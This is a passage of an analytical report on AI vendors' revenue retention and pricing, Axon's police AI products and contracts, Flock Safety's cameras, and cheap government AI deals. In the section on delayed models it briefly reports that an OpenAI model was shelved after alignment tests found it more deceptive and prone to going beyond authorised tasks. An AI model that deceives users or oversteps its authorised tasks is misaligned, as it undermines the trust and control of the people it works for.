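Even if nothing goes wrong, Anthropic can't sustain an NRR of 900%. Its revenue grew 47% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. If it grew that fast every quarter for a year, total revenue would be 4.6 times as high, and NRR, which excludes new customers, would normally be below 460%. An investor who saw NRR fall from 900% to 400% might think customers were losing interest, even though they had quadrupled their spending. Comparing the 900% with a mature vendor's 110% is just as misleading. The quarterly increase in revenue in dollars is more useful, and it has already fallen from $6.8bn in the second quarter to $5.4bn in the third.

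OpenAI's revenue figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a customer buys $1 of AI through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue and OpenAI counts only its share, about 20 cents. American accounting rules allow both. The difference also affects net revenue retention (NRR). If a customer switched from buying OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud to buying the same amount directly from OpenAI, OpenAI's revenue from that customer would rise fivefold, an NRR of 500% with no extra use.

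Run-rate figures are also easily mistaken for ARR. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Anthropic's $65bn run rate its ARR, though most of that revenue came from metered use that customers could have stopped the next day.

### Do stronger models bring in the money?

Charging by use links a model's capability to revenue more directly than a seat fee does. Anthropic charges by the token, and its stronger models cost more per token. Suppose an agent reads 5 million tokens of a company's code and documents and writes 200,000. At the prices Sacra lists, the job costs $12 on Sonnet 5.5, $24 on Opus 5.5 and $60 on Fable 5.1.

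Anthropic's self-service plan for large organisations costs $20 per seat per month, with use charged on top at the token price. A firm with 200 people who each give Opus ten such jobs a month pays $4,000 for seats and $48,000 for use. If it then moves half the jobs to Fable, its bill rises from $52,000 to $88,000, an NRR of 169% with no new users or features. Fable might do the jobs in fewer tokens, which would reduce the difference. But Gupta cites Microsoft research finding that models which reason at length raise token use faster than token prices fall.

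Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, and concludes that new models seem to be the key to growth. That share alone can't establish the conclusion. Customers switch to a new version when it is better or cheaper, and sometimes because the vendor is withdrawing the old one, so a company whose revenue never grew could still earn 80% of it from recent models.

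The third quarter, when Anthropic's models were relatively weak, is a better test. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports slower growth and a return to an operating loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the filing, connects the slower growth with a weak period for Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked several versions of Opus, that Fable had problems over how long it kept customers' data, and that OpenAI's model, Astra, was impressive. Sacra similarly describes companies that use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as each new release changes which model is best.

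The timing fits, but other things may also have slowed growth that quarter. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced revenue by about $600m compared with the second quarter, and Mowshowitz mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. The price cuts explain only part of the slowdown, because adding back the $600m gives growth of about 52%, still far below the previous quarter's 144%, which would be hard to repeat under any conditions.

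Price matters as well as capability. OpenRouter, which passes programmers' requests to many companies' models, ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna third by tokens processed in one week of August 2026, and Claude Opus 5 ninth. Sacra mentions the ranking when discussing OpenAI's price cuts. The ranking doesn't measure spending, since a model that costs a tenth as much per token can process five times the tokens and earn half the money. But it does suggest that a cheap model is good enough for much of the work.

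This evidence suggests that customers pay for a model that is better than the alternatives at its price. A laboratory that stopped improving its model would lose metered revenue as soon as a rival overtook it. Mowshowitz reads the core plan in Anthropic's S-1 as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A company selling shares has legal reasons to list everything that could go wrong, so this warning doesn't prove what drives its managers. But it does mean that Anthropic has told investors its income depends on continuing to build more powerful models.

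Anthropic may be close to that point. Rijo reports that Anthropic wrote in its amended filing that its estimates "indicate that we may imminently meet" a threshold for dramatically faster progress because of AI. The threshold is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to the dangers of its models.

### Computing contracts and the need to grow

Anthropic's computing contracts probably create more pressure to grow than its net revenue retention (NRR) does. Rijo puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, at about $895.4bn. Sacra reports that about $447.5bn of this falls before 2031, or roughly $105bn a year. Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue, multiplied by four, was $68bn. To cover these contracts from revenue alone, before paying any staff, Anthropic would need annual revenue to average at least 55% more than that through 2030.

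*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) explains that much of Anthropic's revenue comes without long-term commitments, while its suppliers can demand payment for years, even for capacity it doesn't use. Sacra puts Anthropic's contracted but unearned revenue at $13.8bn, against $69.8bn of commitments due in the twelve months after September. This comparison exaggerates the danger, since most metered customers will keep paying without a contract, and Anthropic had $146.6bn in cash, investments and available credit. Its public offering should add about $79bn before fees, at the $83 share price announced on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026).

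Contracts like these change what a vendor gains or loses from one more run. In the table at the start of this section, each run costs the vendor 4 cents. If the vendor has already paid for the computers and some stand idle, another run costs almost nothing, so the metered vendor keeps almost all of the 10 cents and the flat-fee vendor loses almost nothing. Both then have a stronger reason to get customers using AI, and the flat-fee vendor has less reason to limit them. When computers are scarce, the reverse is true. Anthropic attributed its $567m operating loss in the third quarter mainly to $5.0bn of computing bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than computing under its long contracts, and $2.0bn for matching donations.

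The two quarters' figures give a rough idea of the effect. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $5.4bn and spending on computing rose by about $4.3bn, or about 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Part of that spending went to research and training, so the extra cost of serving customers was lower. Even so, growth in that quarter was far less profitable than one might expect from the 900% figure.

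Investors have less control over Anthropic than over most listed companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board, and the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Shareholders who wanted faster growth could not easily replace the managers, but they could sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay its staff in stock. Anthropic must also pay for its computing contracts regardless of who controls the votes.

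### Delayed models

Revenue doesn't decide everything model companies do. If it did, they would train and release new models as fast as they could, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently held some back.

On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after the share sale, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improve. Smaller-scale research continues.

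If the next model were to add $5.4bn to quarterly revenue, as much as Anthropic gained in the third quarter, the six-week delay would cost about $2.5bn in revenue. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had interpreted the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He also thought the filing understated how much Anthropic was willing to give up for safety, and the delay supports that view.

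Anthropic's six-week pause is weak evidence that revenue pressure doesn't matter. The pause is short, customers can keep buying the existing models, and a serious misuse of Claude could cost Anthropic more than the delay. A pause that continued after a rival had released a clearly better model, while customers were leaving, would be much stronger evidence.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported in September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, citing OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

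This shows that a safety test can stop a planned release at a company under heavy competition. It is weak evidence of how OpenAI would weigh safety against a large loss of revenue, because a model that deceives its users and goes beyond its instructions is also a poor product for businesses. A replacement arrived soon afterwards, so OpenAI probably lost little revenue.

Both decisions concern how powerful the models are, not which functions customers have. A company could pause its strongest model for a year and still raise its net revenue retention (NRR) by selling the previous model more widely.

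Anthropic's enforcement of its rules may be a more direct test. Sacra reports the company's estimate that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of revenue ($1.7bn–$2.3bn) in the first nine months of 2026. Cutting them off would lower both revenue and NRR. If the share falls quickly in later financial reports, Anthropic is giving up money to enforce its rules. If it stays at 5–7% while revenue grows, either violations are hard to detect or Anthropic is reluctant to give up the money.

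### Customers who spend less

A customer that halves its use halves its metered bill that month, while a customer with annual seats may have to wait a year to do the same. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* warns that token use can get expensive quickly and reports that some organisations have already pulled back because of the cost, though it doesn't say how many. They were clearly a small part of Anthropic's revenue, since existing customers as a group were paying nine times as much as a year before. Their example still matters to vendors because metered revenue can fall so quickly.

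Prepaid credits should help a customer keep to a budget, since the money runs out. But OpenAI offers to recharge the balance automatically when it gets low, and a customer that accepts loses that limit unless it also sets a spending cap. Some of OpenAI's credits also expire, so a customer that buys too many may pay for credits it never uses.

Adding functions can also lose a vendor customers. Spellbook built its contract-review software on Anthropic's models. After Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, which does similar work, Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI, according to a *Forbes* report that Sacra cites. Any model company that sells both to software makers and to their customers faces this risk. Software makers can also reduce their dependence on vendors by building their own models. Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, based one of its models on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese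 company Moonshot lets anyone download and adapt.

Forrester expects public investors to push Anthropic to choose between spending on new abilities, perhaps at a loss, and delivering profits. It predicts that Anthropic will make Claude Code cheaper to run before making it more capable. Forrester made that prediction before Anthropic's accounts were public, and the later figures give it some support. When computing is scarce and expensive, a company can serve more paying customers by making each task cheaper, so a more efficient model may add more revenue than a more powerful one.

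## What happens when the subscriber is a police department?

A city's budget sets how many officers its police department has, so the department can't add users the way a growing company does. Axon's police customers still increase their payments faster than most software companies' customers do. Because officer numbers are nearly fixed, almost all of the growth reflected in Axon's net revenue retention (NRR) has to come from new functions, higher tiers or higher prices.

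### From stun guns to software

Axon began in 1993 as a maker of TASERs, weapons that disable people with an electric current. In 2017 it changed its name from TASER International and offered every American police department free body cameras, software and storage for a year. The offer matches the sign of lock-in described earlier, a low introductory price on a product that stores the customer's data. A department that wanted to leave after the year had to move its evidence elsewhere.

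Software and services brought in about $1.2bn in 2025, or 43% of Axon's revenue, and are more profitable than its devices. In its letter for the second quarter of 2026, Axon (2026) reported a gross margin of 52% on devices, including a boost from tariff refunds, and more than 80% on software alone. After direct costs, the company keeps at least $28 more from $100 of software sales than from $100 of camera and weapon sales.

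Investors have given Axon another reason to sell software. CUNY (2025) reports that Axon's shares fell 9% the day after it missed earnings expectations for the third quarter of 2025, although revenue had grown by nearly a third. Tariffs had raised its hardware costs, and the finance chief, Brittany Bagley, told analysts she expected software growth to begin making up for them.

Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, wants to keep the hardware, describing cameras and TASERs as sockets already on the officer, through which the company can deliver AI. He also told shareholders that "everyone has access to frontier models", so Axon is competing on the functions it can add to devices officers already wear, rather than on having a more powerful model than its rivals. Any effect Axon has on the power of the underlying models comes through what it pays the companies that make them.

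According to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*, two of Axon's ten largest state and local deals in the third quarter of 2025 passed $600 per user per month. At that rate, a department with 1,000 officers would pay $7.2m a year. Because these were among the quarter's largest deals, they show how high the price can go rather than what a typical department pays.

Smith told shareholders that only about 30% of customers were on premium plans at the end of 2025, and that there was substantial room for growth. In August 2026 Axon said that more than 40% of customers took at least one premium product beyond its core weapons, cameras and evidence storage. A department can buy one premium product without moving to a premium plan, so the two figures don't show a ten-point rise.

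### Where the 126% comes from

Axon's NRR was 124% in June 2025, 125% that December and 126% in June 2026. Axon (2026) linked its first-quarter figure, also 125%, to existing customers adopting its newest software. Between June 2025 and June 2026, annual recurring revenue (ARR) rose by $456m to $1,639m. If ARR from customers who already subscribed in June 2025 grew by 26%, they supplied about $308m of the increase, or two-thirds. This estimate is rough because Axon counts slightly different revenue in NRR and ARR.

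24/7 Wall St.'s *Axon Enterprise Q3 2026* (2026) puts Axon's annual recurring revenue at roughly $1.75bn for the third quarter, up 40% in a year. That total includes new customers, so it doesn't show how net revenue retention changed. Subscriptions kept growing even though Axon cut its revenue forecast that quarter because the US government had delayed three orders for counter-drone equipment.

As worded, Axon's August 2026 definition of net revenue retention (NRR) counts TASER warranties in the later month's revenue but not in the earlier month's. If a group of customers paid $100 for software and camera warranties and $5 for TASER warranties in each month, their NRR would be 105% even though their spending had not changed. Careless drafting seems the more likely explanation, but an investor would want to ask Axon about it.

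Axon says that hardly any customers leave. They may stay because they are satisfied or because leaving is too hard. Axon has some evidence that they are satisfied. Police in Brookhaven, Georgia, who use its drones, cameras and live-video software together, reported that they cleared 10% of calls without sending an officer and that overall crime fell 12% in 2025. But crime fell in many American cities that year, and Axon did not compare Brookhaven with similar cities that lacked the technology.

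Axon is also reducing the alternatives. In November 2026 it agreed to invest $1.2bn in the drone maker Skydio and become its only distributor to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada (SecurityInfoWatch, *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights*, 2026). A department that wants a Skydio drone will have to buy it through Axon, even if it would rather use different vendors for its cameras and drones.

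### Paying now for features that come later

The AI Era Plan is a subscription to Axon's AI products, including ones the company has yet to release. Morningstar's *The maker of Taser stun guns says it's becoming an AI company* describes services that draft report narratives from audio transcripts, translate conversations and speed up the review of evidence. In 2025, its first full year, the plan brought in about $750m of bookings, a tenth of Axon's total.

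Bookings are the total value of orders, and police contracts run for years. The $750m is worth $150m a year if it covers five years and $75m a year if it covers ten. Axon's ARR at the end of 2025 was $1,347m, so the plan would eventually add 6% to 11%. In the second quarter of 2026, Axon reported that AI Era revenue had grown nearly 700%. It gave no dollar figure, and a very small base can produce that growth rate.

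When Axon sells modules separately, it earns more each time a department decides to add one. Under the plan, which sells future products in advance, the department decides once, and a city council that approves the plan agrees to a price before the list of functions is complete. Axon then earns nothing extra from a new function until renewal, so it has less reason to hurry, but it also no longer needs anyone to approve a purchase before officers can have the function.

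The plan can also make a department buy more seats than it needs. Axon has acquired Prepared, which makes software for emergency call centres. Axon decides who is eligible for the Prepared products in the plan, and under its standard terms a call centre qualifies only if the police it serves hold AI Era licences for at least a third of their sworn officers. Suppose a department of 300 officers has its own call centre and wants licences for only 40 detectives. It would have to buy about 60 more to get the Prepared products. Where several towns share a call centre, Axon adds up their licences, so if one town cut its licences, its neighbours could lose the products too.

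Axon sets a generous usage limit on Draft One, its report-writing tool. It may restrict an officer who produces more than 300 reports a month for two months or more, but that is about 14 reports every working day, and few officers will ever write that many. The price is in effect a flat fee, so Axon gains little from heavy use during the contract and a lot from selling the plan to more departments.

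### What Axon's managers are paid for

Axon's annual bonus plan for 2025 rewarded senior managers for revenue, profit margin before certain costs, bookings in new markets, and both bookings and adoption of new products. Net revenue retention wasn't one of the measures, but selling new products to existing customers raises several of them.

Reportedly, the two new-product measures each counted for 15% of the bonus, and the adoption measure was new that year. Axon reportedly booked $1,476m of new products against a target of $750m, enough for the highest payment on that measure. The president, finance chief and product chief each received 136% of their target bonus, out of a maximum of 165%. Managers therefore had a direct financial reason to sell new products in 2025.

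The bonus incentive was small next to the executives' shares. At a 15% weight, each measure was worth $90,000 of Bagley's $600,000 target. The performance shares that vested in 2025 were worth $39.5m for her and $87.7m for the president, Joshua Isner. Performance shares vest only if the share price and the company's operations reach set goals. Smith earns a minimum-wage salary and no annual bonus, but he held unvested performance shares worth $386m at the end of 2025. At Axon's share price of about $401 on 5 November 2026, shortly before it cut its forecast, the same shares were worth about $273m. The share price, along with the growth figures investors use to set it, is therefore the first place to look for the pressure to expand.

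### What the standard contract allows

Section 9 of the *Master Services and Purchasing Agreement* (2026), the standard contract Axon released in July, lets the company change the design or features of any device or service without telling the customer. It also lets Axon make a change for some customers and not others, so two departments that bought the same product may have different functions. Microsoft, by comparison, gives administrators at least 30 days' notice of the additions described earlier.

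The contract requires a signed document to change its terms. This requirement doesn't protect a department from new functions, because Axon can add them under section 9 without changing any terms.

Whether a new function costs extra is also largely up to Axon. Subscribers receive upgrades "on an if-and-when available basis", and these can include new functions but not new products that Axon markets as distinct. If Axon adds case summaries to its evidence software, it can release them as an upgrade at no charge or market them as a separate product and sell them. The contract already has separate terms for a summarising product called Brief One.

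Section 10 covers packages that combine existing products with ones Axon hasn't released. A customer gets no refund, credit or further discount if a product arrives late or if the customer chooses not to use part of the package. Suppose a department pays $2m a year for a plan that includes Draft One, and its chief decides that AI should not write reports. The department can leave Draft One switched off, but it still owes $2m. Microsoft's bundles have the same problem, but Axon's customers may also be paying for products that don't exist yet.

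Section 16.3 makes leaving early expensive. If a department bought devices below list price and the contract ends before its term, Axon charges the difference between the full list price and what the department has paid towards them. For example, a department might buy cameras with a list price of $1m for $600,000, in five yearly payments of $120,000. After two years it has paid $240,000. Leaving then would cost it $760,000, compared with the $360,000 it would still owe for the cameras if it stayed. A department can avoid the charge only if it loses its funding and returns the devices within 30 days.

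The contract lets a customer leave only if Axon fails to correct a breach or the customer lacks funding, so a customer cannot leave because it dislikes a new AI function. Some customers have better terms, since Axon tells investors that its $15.1bn of future contracted bookings includes contracts whose termination clauses exclude them from a stricter measure.

A department that leaves Axon has 90 days to download its evidence for free, after which Axon may delete it. Downloading 500 terabytes of video over a constant one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 46 days. Axon charges extra to help move the files and doesn't guarantee that another system will be able to read them.

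### How the AI terms changed in a year

In February 2026, the council of Santa Ana, California, had a contract for police drones on its agenda. The City of Santa Ana's *Agreement for Unmanned Aerial Systems (Drones)* (2026) includes Axon's standard AI appendix from August 2025, which applies only if the city buys a cloud service that uses AI. The council therefore also had before it the terms for AI products that the police might add later.

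Setting the appendix beside the July 2026 contract shows how Axon's own terms moved in eleven months.

| Subject | August 2025 appendix | July 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI on customers' content | Axon and its subcontractors don't do it | They don't, unless the parties agree otherwise in writing |
| Programme that uses customers' data to develop products | Customers choose to join | Customers are in the basic version unless they opt out |
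| Limitations, risks and declining accuracy | Axon will disclose material ones | No such promise in the AI section |
| Outside ethics council | Axon will seek its feedback | Axon will seek its feedback |

The most important change is to the data programme, which now lets Axon use a department's content by default to develop current and future products. Axon removes identifying information and bars its staff from looking at the originals except to carry out or check deletion. It publishes each use before starting, and may begin 15 days after notifying customers. A department can opt out by email at any time, but Axon may keep what it has already made from the data.

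The things Axon may keep include AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, provided they don't contain the customer's content. This is hard to reconcile with its promise not to train on customers' content without written agreement, unless signing the contract counts as that agreement. A city attorney should ask Axon whether it does.

The August 2025 appendix also lists what Axon tracks about its AI products, including daily, weekly and monthly users, how many agencies are on trials, and how many trials turn into paid subscriptions. Any software company would want those figures, but with them Axon's sales staff could know more about how a department uses AI than the council that pays for it does.

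### Does Draft One save time?

Axon's Draft One transcribes an officer's body camera audio and uses a language model to write a first draft of the report. The officer fills in the gaps, corrects the text and signs it. When Axon launched the product in April 2024, it cited an 82% cut in report-writing time at the police department in Fort Collins, Colorado. Saving time is the main selling point, but the strongest published test did not support that claim.

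Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, and his colleagues ran a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. They registered their method in advance, compared how long officers took to write 755 reports with or without the AI tool, and found no significant difference. A further comparison of about 6,000 reports from a whole year gave the same result.

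The trial covered one department and a 2024 product, and measured writing time, not report quality. Newer models may need less correction. But much of the work is reading the draft, checking it against memory and adding what the camera didn't record, and a better model removes only some of that. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also tried Draft One and decided not to buy it because it hadn't saved the time they hoped for.

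Departments keep buying Draft One all the same. In November 2026 Axon announced that the sheriff's office in Riverside County, California, was adding it to help with report writing (Twelve Data, *Axon Enterprise, Inc*, 2026). Officers may dislike writing reports and find it easier to edit a draft. That would be real demand, though a finance department that expected more hours on patrol might not think the software worth the money.

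### The draft as evidence

A police report is often the first account of a crime that a prosecutor, a judge or a defence lawyer reads, and many cases end in a plea without anyone testing it at trial. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, an American law professor, has argued that a mistake in an AI draft can therefore affect the decision to charge, the bail hearing and the plea before anyone notices it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) warns that officers see things the camera misses, and that an officer who reads a draft based on the recording may leave those things out, or may come to remember the draft's account instead of what they saw.

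In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept reports written with AI. It cited a draft that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. Under section 10 of the current contract, a department whose prosecutor refused such reports would still pay for the tool.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found in 2025 that Draft One didn't keep the original draft, so once an officer had finished a report, nobody could tell which sentences came from the software. An officer challenged in court could blame the AI for an error, and the defence would have no draft to check that claim against.

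Axon replies that the officer remains the author. Officers must review and sign each report, the software leaves blanks they must complete, and departments can limit its use to minor incidents. An Axon product manager defended discarding the drafts by saying that keeping them would create more disclosure work for police and prosecutors. That is probably true, but disclosure is how the defence learns of mistakes. The July 2026 contract makes the customer responsible for verifying the accuracy of AI-generated reports.

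A 2025 California law requires police to state when AI helped write a report and to keep the first draft for as long as the report itself. Riverside County's deputies will therefore have records that officers using the same product elsewhere might not.

### What Axon's ethics boards changed

Axon set up an outside ethics board for AI in 2018. The following year the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify putting it on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it. The board thus stopped a product that Axon could have sold to departments already using its cameras.

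The arrangement broke down in June 2022. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced plans for a drone armed with a TASER to stop such attacks. Most of the board had already opposed even a limited police trial of armed drones. Nine members resigned in protest, and Axon paused the project. The board affected the outcome only through these resignations, which also ended the nine members' say in later decisions.

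Axon replaced the board with the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, made up of community leaders and academics. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could recognise faces on a watch list. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had served on the board, criticised the company for going ahead without enough public debate. Axon described the test as early research, and the technology had improved since 2019, but the company had still chosen to end its restraint after about six years.

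Axon says the current council advises its directors and helps with training, toolkits and product reviews. The standard contract requires the company to seek the council's feedback but not to follow it. A list of products that Axon had changed or dropped on the council's advice would be better evidence of the council's influence than a description of its duties.

### Flock Safety's cameras

Flock Safety, a private company in Atlanta, rents out cameras that read the licence plates of passing cars. Police can search the records by plate or by a car's appearance, and their searches can often include other departments' records. A camera has typically cost about $3,000 a year. Flock owns the equipment and can change what it does through software.

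Some of those changes went well beyond reading plates. Flock added a search that accepts ordinary descriptions of a vehicle instead of a plate number. In 2025 it advertised that its gunshot detectors, microphones that cities had installed to listen for shots, would also listen for people in distress, such as someone screaming. A city that had approved a gunshot detector could therefore end up with a microphone that picked out human voices.

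Flock's standard agreement with public agencies has let it change its platform when it considers the change useful for certain purposes, including strengthening its own competitive position. That permission is broader than Axon's section 9 in one respect, because it explicitly allows changes that benefit the vendor rather than the customer.

Because Flock is private, it doesn't have to publish its net revenue retention (NRR), and outsiders can't tell how much of its growth comes from cities it already serves. Flock also has a reason to turn on features that don't raise a city's bill. Each department that shares its records makes the network more useful to every other department, so a sharing setting can help Flock sell cameras in the next town.

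Data sharing turned several cities against Flock. In August 2025, an audit by Illinois's secretary of state found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois drivers' data. Flock said it had paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies. Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract. Flock took cameras down there, then put them back up without the city's permission, and the city had to order it to remove them. In Mountain View, California, the police chief switched the cameras off in early 2026 after learning that a nationwide search setting had been active in 2024 without his department's approval, and the city then ended its contract.

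Denver tried to renegotiate instead. Its council rejected an extension in May 2025, and that October the mayor agreed to a short one on stricter terms. Only Colorado agencies that accepted Denver's conditions could search its data, and Flock faced a $100,000 penalty if it shared the data with the federal government. Other cities have relied on local surveillance laws, which require a council vote before the police adopt a new technology. Both approaches depend on someone noticing when the city's existing cameras gain new capabilities.

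## Why do governments keep adding to AI subscriptions?

A company manager who wants another software module needs a budget and perhaps a signature. A public body usually needs money that a legislature or council has approved for the year, and it normally has to invite competing bids for a large purchase. These rules are a serious obstacle to a new vendor but a much smaller one to a vendor that already has a contract.

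Yearly budgets favor vendors that can start with almost nothing over those that want a large new sum at once. An official who wants a $370,000 AI tool next month will probably have no money budgeted for it. If the first year is free, the official can accept now and ask for the money in the next budget, when staff already use the tool and will argue for keeping it.

Long contracts also encourage additions. During a five-year contract, rivals have few chances to win the customer. The price of the original purchase is often fixed, so the vendor's main way to earn more before renewal is to sell additions, which it can offer under terms the customer's lawyers have already approved.

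Many public bodies also have few technical staff, and some rely on the seller for advice about how much to buy. Carahsoft resells software to the US government and earns money when agencies renew. Its web page *Microsoft 365 Copilot, Azure Cloud Services, and Dynamics 365 Procurement* tells agencies how to get the most from their Copilot discounts. It recommends tracking time saved and the quality of the work, which is good advice, and also turning the results into an "executive value story" and planning the renewal early.

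### Using another body's competition

In 2026 officials in Lake City, Florida, proposed buying drone video equipment and services for the police from Axon without inviting bids. The City of Lake City's *Resolution No 2026-045* (2026), a draft for an April council meeting, relies on a competition that Sourcewell, a public purchasing cooperative in Minnesota, had already held. More than 50,000 public bodies, schools and non-profit organisations in the United States and Canada can buy through Sourcewell's contracts, a practice purchasing officials call "piggybacking".

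Buying through a cooperative such as Sourcewell makes sense for a small city. Running a competition takes months of staff time, and a cooperative of that size can attract more bidders and lower prices than one town could. But the vendor's products keep changing after the bidding ends. Sourcewell took proposals until October 2023 and awarded Axon its contract in February 2024. The contract runs to December 2027 and allows three one-year renewals, so Lake City could still be buying in late 2030 based on bids from 2023.

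Axon launched Draft One, its AI report writer, two months after the award, so Sourcewell can't have compared the finished product with a rival's. Sourcewell had asked for video surveillance systems with related equipment, software and accessories. An AI report writer may or may not count as "related software", but the vendor and the police department would both have reason to argue that it does. Lake City's draft agreement covers the drone quote and, at the city's discretion, any other projects to which the contract's goods and services may apply.

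A city that piggybacks doesn't have to accept every term the vendor offers. If Lake City's agreement conflicts with Sourcewell's, the city's prevails. The draft also requires Axon to supply electronic records on request in a format that works with the city's systems, which Axon's standard contract does not guarantee.

### Only one possible supplier

A public body can also skip bidding if it decides that only one company can supply what it needs. In October 2023 the council of Miami Springs, Florida, voted 5–0 to buy 45 TASER 10 weapons from Axon, with training and software, for up to $199,800 over five years. The council's *Resolution No. 2023-4131* (2023) described Axon as the sole provider and exempted the purchase from competitive bidding.

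The council was right that only Axon makes the TASER 10, but it had described its need by naming the product. A city that asked for a weapon less dangerous than a gun might have had other bidders. Miami Springs was replacing older TASERs that its officers already knew, which is a practical reason to stay with the same maker, but it also lets one purchase lead to the next without competitive bidding.

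The stun guns came with 46 licences for Axon's online evidence system, the software through which Axon sells its other products. Axon's terms also cover repeat purchases, so the city can buy more of the same products by accepting a new quote.

Under those terms, the subscription renews automatically for another five years. Axon may then raise the price of a TASER plan bought on its own to the list price at the time, and the prices of other products by up to 3% a year, or about 16% by the fifth year. The council had authorised only $199,800, so a renewal should come back to it for a vote. By then, voting no would mean ending a contract and taking weapons away from officers, which is harder than declining to buy them in the first place.

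### Microsoft's free security upgrades

After cyberattacks on US agencies in the early 2020s, President Biden asked technology companies for help. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150m in technical services. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that the company also had a commercial plan, known inside Microsoft as the White House Offer. Microsoft gave federal agencies its security products free for a limited time and sent consultants to install them.

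Large parts of the federal government, including every branch of the Defense Department, accepted Microsoft's free offer. Agencies began paying when the free period ended, according to a PYMNTS summary of ProPublica's investigation. Former Microsoft sales leaders compared the method to handing out free samples. ProPublica reported that Microsoft planned to bring in billions of dollars of new revenue and shut competitors out of federal contracts. Agencies replaced other companies' security products and moved work to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

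Microsoft told ProPublica that its only aim was to meet the administration's urgent request for better security. It said there was no guarantee that agencies would buy the products afterwards, and that they were free to use other vendors. The need was real, and some of it came from Microsoft's own software. The Russian-linked attackers behind the 2020 SolarWinds breach had exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product, according to Android Authority.

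Microsoft's reply and ProPublica's account can both be accurate, because an agency can be allowed to leave and still find leaving too expensive. After a free year, replacing Microsoft's product and retraining staff might cost more than a cheaper rival would save. Giving away security software is especially effective because an official who removes it will get the blame if an attack succeeds during the switch.

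### ChatGPT for a dollar

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other US federal agencies can use. In 2025 it began agreeing on single government-wide prices with software companies, under a programme called OneGov. The four best-known AI offers began that August and September.

| Vendor | First offer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency for a year | From October 2026 to December 2028, no seat fee and 50% off metered use |
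| Anthropic | Claude for $1 | After a one-month extension, 40% off metered use until January 2029 |
| Google | Gemini at $0.47 per agency | The same price, extended twice, to 28 February 2027 |
| Microsoft | Copilot free for up to 12 months for agencies on its G5 package | 50% off in the second year and 25% off in the third |

The first prices were close to zero, according to OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) and GSA's announcements about Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. A GSA spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that ChatGPT Enterprise had previously cost agencies $191 per user per year. An agency with 1,000 users went from paying $191,000 a year to paying $1.

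Sources differ on whether some of these offers cost $1 per agency or $1 per user. GSA's *OneGov IT*, a list of the agreements, lists ChatGPT at $1 per user, but OpenAI and the GSA spokesperson both described a price of $1 for the whole agency. For an agency of 10,000 people the difference is $9,999, far less than the $1.9m it would have paid before.

By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for the AI products, giving about 3.4 million people access, according to a GSA official cited in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). That September GSA (2026) put the savings from the AI agreements at about $1.4bn, or roughly $400 for each of 3.5 million employees, but didn't explain the calculation in its announcement. If GSA compared the new price with the old price for everyone who got access, the figure is far too high. An agency that would have bought 100 ChatGPT subscriptions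 for $19,100, but instead gave the product to 1,000 people for $1 in total, saved $19,099, not $190,999.

Lawyers objected from the start. Centre Law Group's *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* lists several concerns, including that prices so far below the usual $20 to $35 per user per month might not count as commercially reasonable. It also warns that a very low first-year price, with no clear price for later years, could reduce competition when the contracts came up for renewal.

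### The end of the first offers

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, made the strongest case that the cheap year would hurt agencies later. She argued in a March 2026 paper that the deals' real drawbacks, such as dependence on the product and a weaker negotiating position, appear after the low price has led agencies to adopt it. She expected most of the dependence to come from habit, because staff arrange their work around a tool and switching is a nuisance even when the data could move easily. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote. Federal purchasing rules also warn against suppliers who bid below cost to win a contract and recover the loss later.

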